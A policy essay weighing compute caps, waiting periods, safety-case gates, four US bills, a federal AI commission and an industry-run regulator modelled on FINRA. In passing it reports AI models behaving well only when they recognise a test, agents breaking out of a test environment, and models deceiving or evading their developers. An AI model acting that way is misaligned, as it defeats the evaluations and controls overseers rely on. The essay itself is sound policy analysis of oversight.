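A company could get around a gate without hidden computers. It writes the safety case and knows much more about the model than the reviewers do, so it can emphasise favourable evidence. It can also avoid tests that might reveal problems. Westover worries that gates would discourage companies from releasing models or testing them on tasks where they might behave badly, such as hacking exercises. Outsiders would then know less about what the newest models can do. Even if the company is honest, reviewers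 could be misled because models that recognise tests may behave well under review.

### Caps or gates?

Amodei is open to both caps and gates. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he is more "enthusiastic" about gates, which block models that lack adequate safeguards, because they give companies an incentive to build safer technology. A cap gives careful and careless companies the same allowance, while a gate lets a company that finds a better way to control its models move faster than one that doesn't.

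The AI Futures Project prefers caps, and Westover gives the reasons in detail. One is that a gate might act too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake before the edge, even if they know exactly where it is, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Another is that a model can be dangerous even if the company never uses or releases it, because thieves could steal it or the methods for building it.

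Westover's other main reason is that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on their own judgment while companies pressed them to let development continue. Westover expects they would usually give in, so companies would keep taking the same risks with official approval. Reviewers might also favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety. A gate could instead hold companies back for so long that an adversary overtakes them.

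These are good reasons not to rely on a gate alone, but they don't justify doing without one. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable but still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, because otherwise the public has to trust companies to weigh its interests against their own. With only a cap, a company could keep using a finished model that turned out to be dangerous, as long as it stayed within its 15%.

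The disagreement is also partly about timing. In August, Lifland and colleagues called a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, their best guess at the ideal system. They liked it for much the same reason as Amodei: it would give companies an incentive to choose safer methods, even ones that were ten times less efficient. But they thought it would take longer to prepare and could go badly wrong if the people running it were incompetent or malicious. Westover argued in November that governments shouldn't wait for a mature science of risk before slowing development.

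Westover's case is stronger on this point, because an auditor can check a date or count chips now, while reviewers of safety cases are still working out what good evidence looks like. But a cap or waiting period won't adjust as people learn more about the danger unless someone has the power to change it. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory, the best speed limit adapts to new information. A cap that stayed at 15% would needlessly delay benefits if safety research had solved the main problems, and might be much too loose after a serious warning.

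Waiting periods are also easier to enforce than gates. elifland and romeo think compute caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, although they might change their minds. They would prefer to combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period does more in the long run. If one turns out to be much easier to pass into law, they would support that one.

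*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a Californian bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026. From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model in that research, while still letting them test it, sell it and use it for safety work. The rules would cover companies that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The AI Futures Project strongly supports the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

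Under this bill, the waiting period starts when the developer last changes the model's weights. Each small improvement would restart the wait, so the developer would eventually have to leave the model unchanged for the full period before using it.

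## A federal AI commission

A state that limits AI research may push it into another state, which is a good reason to set any limit at the federal level. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward four serious proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Each would let the federal government block dangerous models, but only the last two would give it direct power over how fast AI capabilities advance. All four would put the regulator inside the president's administration.

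### The four bills

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, through its AI testing centre | New cabinet department |
| Trigger | A model the government judges dangerous | Release of an advanced model | Internal use or release; emergencies | Development of advanced AI |
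| Power to block | Yes | Yes, no release without approval | Yes | Yes, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Power over capability pace | None directly | None directly, though approval takes time | Limits on capability growth or on inputs | Pause until the department has made rules |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary |
| Start | Not reported | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | Pause comes first, approvals follow the rules |

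The FRONTIER Act requires the least of companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compared that draft with the state laws, the draft would have counted safety incidents in which nobody was harmed, but not cases where a model deceives its developer. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

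The sponsors then narrowed their proposal. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, as Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's requirements for developers varied with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reported that the government could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, and that the bill would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Preemption still had support in September, when Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described another draft that would have overridden state AI laws. Trahan's revised bill would not override stronger state laws, but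 Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. The bill would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require every AI company to accept independent monitors. But like the state laws, the licensing requirement would leave a company free to use a model in its own research before releasing it.

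The SAFE AI Act covers internal use as well. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three Commerce Department bills with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, internally or externally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

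The draft also gives power over the pace of AI to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make companies specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. A compute cap would count as a limit on inputs. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

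If CAISI could not reject a company's number, the company could promise to improve no faster than it already planned to. Still, it helps that the draft mentions the rate of growth. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides questions of vast economic and political significance, so a regulator that tried to slow the whole industry under a general duty to keep AI safe would probably lose in court.

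The draft's worst feature is the 18-month delay before most of it takes effect. At the rate of early 2026, 10 to 20 new models would take first place on Epoch's capability index in that time. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, CAISI couldn't limit growth until about the end of 2028. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but Jacobs described it as a power for "serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A model that doubled the speed of its developer's research might not qualify.

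The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made rules. Developers would then have to file plans before starting work and get approval before releasing anything, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

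Today's models might not be legal under the bill. The ban covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to change their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This seems right, given that OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment last summer. The bill would therefore work as a halt, and the pace afterwards would depend on what the department approved. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

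### Sunstein's commission

The law professor Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation for part of the Obama administration, has proposed a different kind of regulator. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) is a set of sixteen short notes he calls preliminary and tentative. The commission would have five members, including a chair. Sunstein prefers several members, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to a single head, as at the Environmental Protection Agency, because a group deliberates more and brings more perspectives to the top of the agency.

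In some cases the commission might have to consult the secretaries of defence and state and the director of the White House budget office. Within 90 days of its creation, it might also have to report on the dangers of AI, perhaps in classified and public versions. This would help govern the pace of AI, because the commission could demand information from companies and publish the first official estimate of how much AI is speeding up their research.

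Sunstein would let the commission investigate, require regular reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". He is unsure whether it should license models and whether AI companies should pay for the commission. He doesn't mention a limit on pace, so Congress would have to add one explicitly.

The commission would also struggle to set that limit quickly. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, which often takes more than a year. It can skip these steps for good cause, and Sunstein would add an explicit emergency power, but a permanent limit isn't an emergency order.

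Sunstein also suggests that the commission should generally weigh costs against benefits. Suppose a 60-day waiting period would cost the economy $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The waiting period would be worth having if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. One expert could defend an estimate of 0.1 points and another 5 points, and no existing data would show who was right. The result would depend heavily on who reviewed the analysis, and the White House budget office usually reviews the analyses of agencies that the president controls.

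### Why the president could fire the commissioners

Sunstein thinks there is a good argument for making the commission an independent agency, one whose heads the president can't dismiss at will. Independence would reduce political pressure on decisions worth billions of dollars to particular companies. But he thinks Congress probably no longer has the constitutional power to create such an agency.

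The Constitution gives executive power to the president and doesn't say who may dismiss officials. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress gave officials at many other agencies similar protection. The Court began to limit this power in *Seila Law* (2020), when it refused to let Congress protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

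In *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), the Court let President Trump keep two officials out of office while they challenged their dismissals, one from the National Labor Relations Board and the other from a board that hears federal employees' appeals. In December 2025 the justices heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, about Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner, which raised the question of whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. By September 2026, Sunstein described independent agencies as having landed on "the constitutional garbage heap", though the Court had spared the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others.

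The Court explained the Federal Reserve exception briefly in *Wilcox*, calling the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the first two national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that the Fed's independence rests on the same legal foundations as that of other independent agencies. Whichever view is right, an exception based on two centuries of banking history is unlikely to cover a new AI commission.

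There is also a democratic argument against independence. Voters can remove a president who slows AI too much or too little, but they can't remove a commissioner with a fixed term. This argument is stronger for AI than for most subjects because a decision to slow the whole field affects nearly everyone, and expertise alone can't settle how much risk people should accept.

### What could replace independence

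Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it would embarrass the president. Congress has several stronger options, but each has a gap.

A dedicated source of money would protect the commission from yearly budget fights, but it wouldn't help if the president appointed leaders who didn't want to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But the bureau's director has to request the money, and in February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, requested none for the following quarter.

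Staggered terms would normally stop one president from choosing all five commissioners at once, but they offer little protection if the president can fire commissioners before their terms end. Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025. Dismissals can also leave an agency with too few members to act. The National Labor Relations Board needs three members to decide cases, and it fell to two when Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox.

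The law's default therefore matters when too few commissioners remain to act. Suppose the law requires a 60-day wait for every new frontier model and lets three of five commissioners shorten it. If the president fires three of them, the wait stays at 60 days until the Senate confirms replacements. If the law instead leaves companies free until three commissioners vote for a wait, the same dismissals prevent any new limit. Writing the limit into the statute is probably the best substitute for independence, because the president can't remove the limit by firing commissioners.

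A limit set in a statute is hard to adapt to new evidence. Congress could compromise by fixing a range, such as a wait of 60 to 90 days, and letting the commission choose within it. The commission would also need a way to go outside the range temporarily, provided it published its reasons.

A company can sue if the commission unlawfully blocks its model, but the public has less protection if the commission fails to act. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. A president who wanted faster AI could leave the limit on the books and tell the commission to ignore violations. Congress could reduce this problem by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal limit, as it did with the children's online privacy law. Keeping stronger state laws in force would also help, because the president can't fire state officials.

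### Favouritism and concentrated power

Opponents of a blocking power have good reason to worry about favouritism. A new model may hold the lead for only a month or two, so a president who delayed one company for 60 days could hand its customers to a competitor. Even if the president never used the power, executives who knew that their next release depended on the White House would be careful about what they said and whom they funded.

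But the government already has some of this power, without clear rules for using it. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review (Obernolte and Trahan, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A law could at least require published standards, written reasons, deadlines and a quick appeal.

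This reply is only partly convincing, because the bills would also add powers that the government doesn't clearly have now, such as control over how a company uses its own models. A law could limit abuse by letting the government block models only in extreme cases. Anthropic took this approach in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

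*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would be useless for governing pace, since a rapid rise in capabilities isn't an imminent attack. But a narrow threshold makes sense for emergency orders against a single company, which are the easiest power to abuse. A speed limit that applies to every frontier developer gives a president fewer chances to favor particular companies. Congress could therefore write the general limit broadly and the power to single out one company narrowly.

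A related worry is that any body able to stop AI would itself be dangerously powerful. The department in the Sanders and Casar bill would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. But the power to stop a model doesn't include the power to use it, and leaving the decision to about five companies also concentrates power. Exemptions are a bigger danger than the veto. If the limit covered companies but not military or intelligence projects, the government could end up with the most capable models while everyone else waited, so a limit should apply to the government's own projects too.

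### Can the government hire enough experts?

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards with industry and has no tradition of policing it. The bills would give officials there, or in a new office nearby, the much harder job of judging safety evidence from companies that know far more about their models, before the next model arrived.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a framework that relies on private assessors, warns that CAISI can enforce a requirement to pass an assessment only as far as its capacity allows. With too few staff, CAISI would have to either approve models it hadn't properly checked or delay every developer. The review also notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new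 industry of private assessors. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach over that of the other two Commerce Department bills, which rely on outside organisations.

Staffing a federal testing centre may be feasible. The $84 million a year that Watney wants for one would pay for 210 specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, or about 40 for each of five companies, compared with the six people METR has inside Anthropic. Hiring that many would leave nothing for computing power, however, and Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $200 million a year on evaluation. Congress would probably need to provide several times what Watney suggests, or charge the developers for it.

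Pay is a bigger problem. Most federal specialists earn less than $200,000, far below what AI companies offer experienced researchers. Congress has let several financial regulators set their own, higher pay scales, and it could do the same for an AI commission. *We need a Department of AI* (Orynbayev, 2026), by a former deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, argues that a fully staffed department would do better than a single AI "czar", partly because civil servants who stay close to the companies could draft rules faster. A compute cap would need fewer scarce experts than a safety-case gate, because accountants and data-centre engineers could do much of the checking.

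### Trump's position and a temporary commission

Trump opposes most of this. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described superintelligence as a race that the United States was winning, Roll Call reported. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted that Trump's resistance to more oversight put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk. In November, he said he didn't mind guardrails if they left the country ahead of China, according to Reuters, but Bloomberg later reported that he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

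His administration has been more interventionist than this suggests. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. But Trump could veto any of the four bills, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

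Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, would begin with a temporary commission. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), she proposes that it include leaders of congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. It would have six months to produce a first report on four subjects:

- what the federal government's role is and which capabilities it urgently needs
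- what developers and users of AI are responsible for, and how to enforce it
- how companies, agencies and allies should share information
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

A body that only gives advice avoids the constitutional problem, because its members don't exercise executive power and have little reason to fear dismissal. It can also include serving members of Congress, who couldn't sit on a commission that enforces the law. And it could work out details the bills leave open, such as how to measure a limit on capability growth.

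Baird's precedents are the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second precedent is less encouraging than she suggests, because the main reforms came more than three years after the attacks. A private task force started work in April 2002 and within six months had a blueprint for sharing intelligence, which some agencies began to follow. But the official 9/11 Commission did not report until July 2004, and Congress passed the reforms that December.

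Baird herself would require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews without waiting for the report. If Congress created her commission in January 2027, the first report would arrive in July. Lawmakers could write a bill in the meantime, or they could use the commission as an excuse to put one off. To avoid that delay, Congress could first pass a modest fixed limit that expires a few months after the report, so that it would have to decide whether to renew the limit.

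## An industry-run regulator on the model of finance

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs and pays for, and that writes and enforces rules under a public supervisor. Congress has used this arrangement for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing, but the usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) argues that such a body could recover some of the independence that federal agencies have lost. The president can fire federal commissioners but not the directors of a private organisation, and this difference has mattered more since June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in the president's favour.

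### How FINRA works

Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA. An AI company is free to leave the White House accord, but a broker that left FINRA would have to give up most of its business.

Members pay fees that depend on their revenue, staff and trading. Fines go into separate accounts with restrictions on their use, according to FINRA (2026), so the organisation has less reason to fine firms to raise money.

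The board approves new rules and sends them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. After a public comment period, the SEC normally has 45 days to decide, according to PIABA's *Finra proposes nixing recordkeeping rules for outside RIA activity*, though it can extend the process to about eight months. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Eight months is quick for a federal rule, but several new frontier models could come out in that time.

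FINRA's staff examine firms' records and bring disciplinary cases, which can end in a fine, a suspension or a ban from the industry. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An industry-run AI regulator trying to shut down a developer's work might face the same limit, and would then need a government official to act quickly.

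FINRA lists 23 board seats: 12 for public governors, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, but they can have worked in the industry before. The current 12 include a former finance chief of the broker Piper Sandler and a former technology chief of Morgan Stanley.

### The July 2026 plan

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a frontier AI standards body modelled on FINRA. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar (carried in Claims Journal, 2026). According to the report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The plan was meant to satisfy banks that feared AI-assisted hacking as well as AI companies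 that resented the government's improvised restrictions on their models.

Bloomberg couldn't establish what tests the regulator would require, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows a lot about supervising industry-run regulators, but Thomas notes that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, described a later Treasury version of the plan, in which the regulator would report to a Treasury official rather than the SEC. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The accord that Trump signed on 29 September created no regulator.

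Hassabis and Thomas give more detail about what they want:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly all brokers that serve the public | Nobody at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Who pays | Member firms | AI companies | Providers of computing power, through a levy |
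| Who governs | 12 public and 10 industry governors, plus the chief executive | Independent technical experts | A board where independent governors outnumber industry by two or three |
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal government | An enlarged CAISI within the Commerce Department |
| What it checks | Brokers' conduct | Models, up to 30 days before release | Models before release or internal use |

Hassabis's version would do little to slow how fast AI capabilities advance. A developer could use a new model for its own research during the 30-day review, and customers would get the model at most a month later. Thomas would require models to pass safety tests before their developers used them internally, which could slow recursive self-improvement if the tests were demanding. Neither proposal directly limits the speed of development.

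### Money, access and secrets

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, current or former AI policy advisers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy work through what such a body would need. They start from the problem that companies would be paying their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities turned out to be nearly worthless.

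Under the proposal, funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" means, and AI companies would pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations, for example the research organisation RAND on national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology on civil rights.

Neutral funding would protect a pace limit better than seats on a board would. If AI companies paid the people who decide how large a jump in capability triggers a waiting period, they could influence the limit without voting on it. But the article doesn't say where the neutral funding would come from. Congress is the obvious source, and relying on it would mean yearly budget fights.

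Evaluators also need access that a company can't withdraw after a bad review. Anthropic, for example, could withdraw METR's access. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement that would provide several years of both funding and access, covering internal models as well as released ones.

FINRA offers little guidance on secrecy because its examiners' findings, such as a broker overcharging pensioners, aren't national secrets. A finding that an AI model can disable a power grid may be one. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want secrecy rules in place before the first sensitive finding. Ratings would be public, reports to the laboratory would be confidential, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats, but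 the government would not write the tests. Public ratings could include an estimate of how fast each company's research was accelerating, though companies would probably argue that this estimate should be confidential.

They also want to make evaluation a career, with scholarships and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step towards working for an AI company. Thomas would pay engineers about $1 million a year, which a private body could do more easily than a federal agency.

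Because the science of testing is immature, Nguyen and colleagues think the body should certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at one point in time. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups and fund assessments of effects on rights, because allies could otherwise dismiss the results as an American industry's judgment of itself.

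### A standards board with auditors

Gadinis would start from what AI companies already do. Microsoft, for instance, has a committee that writes its AI rules, an office that enforces them and a review process for sensitive uses, which has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. Microsoft once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis thinks companies lack an independent written standard and auditors who check whether they met it.

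Accounting provides the precedent. In 1973, professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. Those bodies ran it for about 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the committee became an independent board, whose full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

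A standard of this kind could include a pace rule. For example, it could require a company to wait 60 days before using a new model in its research, and auditors could check the dates. But a private board can't force anyone to adopt its standards. In accounting, governments and stock exchanges required companies to follow them, and Gadinis's board would need similar help before it could hold back a developer that preferred to keep going.

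Independent boards can also give way under pressure. In the early 1990s, the American accounting standards board wanted companies to count employee stock options as an expense. Technology companies lobbied against the change, the Senate condemned it by 88 votes to 9 in 1994, and the board backed down. It didn't require the change until 2004. A private board that tried to slow AI development would threaten far more money than one that changed how companies report their profits.

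### Evidence from finance

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Obama, thinks AI needs more than an industry-run regulator. His article *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* focuses on how to make laboratories decide in the public interest. An earlier Brookings article by Wheeler and Blair Levin, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, called for enforceable safety standards for every company, because otherwise some would cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences. Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), in *Lawfare Daily*, summarised Wheeler's case for a new agency, which is that existing ones lack the necessary culture, structure and staff.

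In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, Steele (2026) similarly concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

That history gives Wheeler and Steele a good deal of support. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, a market that FINRA's predecessor then owned. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The industry's own regulator should have been looking for this pattern. In 1996 the SEC found that the regulator had enforced its rules inadequately and that dealers had undue influence over it.

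The public majority on FINRA's board dates from the SEC's 1996 order. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve an industry majority instead, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Public governors would hold 5 of 13 seats on the smallest permitted board and 9 of 20 on the largest. FINRA argues that it sold Nasdaq long ago, that professional staff control enforcement and that the SEC still supervises it. These are reasonable points, but the request also shows that a safeguard in an SRO's charter may last only until its supervisor is sympathetic to the industry.

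FINRA's disciplinary record is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied more than a million financial advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA could have barred more of them. However, the economists could do the study only because FINRA makes advisers' records public. They also had no government-run regulator of the same firms to compare with FINRA.

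A government regulator might not have been tougher on powerful firms. Gadinis examined the SEC's own cases against brokers and found that it treated large firms and their employees more leniently than small firms for similar violations and harm. That should worry anyone designing an AI regulator, since every frontier developer is large.

#### Why auditors lost control of their own discipline

Until 2002, American accounting firms checked each other's work through peer reviews. No major firm had ever failed one. Arthur Andersen passed a review by Deloitte weeks after its client Enron went bankrupt in an accounting scandal in December 2001. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. A separate board was supposed to oversee the system, but the profession funded it and in 2000 had refused to pay for some of its investigations.

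Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its budget. Most of the money comes from companies that sell shares to the public, so auditors can't cut it off. The board's inspectors reported that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed for 2023, the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion. The inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but their finding is hard to reconcile with decades of peer reviews in which every major firm passed.

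#### Examiners who work inside banks

Placing examiners inside a company doesn't guarantee their independence either. American regulators station examiners full-time at the largest banks, the arrangement Amodei has in mind for embedded evaluators. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks, avoided confrontation and needed a consensus before raising a problem. Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, and one person Beim interviewed had seen it set in within three weeks.

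Financial Planning's *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds* quotes the governance expert Nell Minow, who said that an industry needs at least a generation to capture a government agency completely, but only "five minutes" to capture a self-regulator.

Examiners can also see a problem and fail to act. By early 2010, federal examiners at Wells Fargo knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's sales targets. They raised the subject with a senior executive but didn't make the bank investigate properly. Employees kept opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and regulators didn't fine the bank for it until 2016. These examiners had legal powers that METR's team at Anthropic lacks.

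Bank regulators rotate examiners to stop them from growing too close to one bank. An AI regulator could do the same, but an evaluator who moved from evaluating OpenAI to evaluating Anthropic would carry knowledge that could speed up Anthropic's research. Separate teams for each company would protect secrets better but leave evaluators more exposed to capture.

### Would AI companies vote to slow down?

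A company that wouldn't slow down alone might still vote for a rule that slows everyone. In the racing game described earlier, each company gets 2 if both race and 3 if both slow down. Each is afraid to slow down first, but a binding rule removes that fear, so both should vote for it. An SRO has an advantage over a pledge because it penalizes members who defect after the vote.

The companies aren't equal, though. Suppose the leader expects a payoff of 4 from continued racing and its rival expects 1, while a common limit would give each of them 3. The rival votes for the limit and the leader votes against it. Thomas expects members to want their rivals scrutinised, which helps here, but the same rivalry also affects which limit they choose. Companies that are behind would like a waiting period that applies only to models above the current record, since it would let them catch up. The company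 with the most chips would prefer a cap on the share of computing power spent on research, since that would keep it ahead. Both rules might be accepted as safety measures, and a board dominated by the industry could choose between them on commercial grounds.

Fear of a harsher law can make even the leading company vote for a limit. Suppose a company would lose $1 billion from an industry-imposed 30-day wait and $3 billion from a 90-day wait that the government might otherwise impose. If the industry's rule would prevent the government's, the company should support it once the chance of government action exceeds one in three. If that chance is only 10%, the company should reject any industry rule that would cost it more than $300 million. An industry-run regulator is therefore likely to be about as strict as the threat of government action makes it, and that threat is weak under a president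 as hostile to regulation as Trump. California's bill to cap research computing power may be a stronger threat.

The power grid is one case where a regulatory threat worked. After gunmen attacked a Californian substation in 2013, federal regulators ordered the grid's self-regulatory organisation (SRO) to write a security standard within 90 days. It delivered one in 11 weeks, and the regulators approved it in November 2014, about eight months after their order. Thomas would go further and let the supervisor write its own rule if the industry's response was inadequate. Without that power, Thomas warns, an SRO's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop.

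Foreign competition would make members more reluctant to vote for a limit. Thomas would bar foreign models from American businesses unless they met the same rules, which would protect members' sales at home. But this wouldn't stop Moonshot from improving its models in China, so members could still vote against a limit on the ground that they would lose their lead.

The composition of the board could determine whether a limit passes. On a board like FINRA's current one, the 12 public governors could pass a limit even if all 10 industry governors and the chief executive voted against it, but they couldn't if the board had the industry majority that FINRA has requested. Thomas's design has a subtler weakness, because new independent governors would need the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones. The companies could therefore keep out anyone known to favour a slower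 pace.

It would be safer to let Congress or the public supervisor set the limit, and leave the industry's body to work out how to measure it. Companies know best how to log computing jobs or tell one version of a model from another. They would also have a reason to do this well, since each would want proof that its rivals were obeying the same limit.

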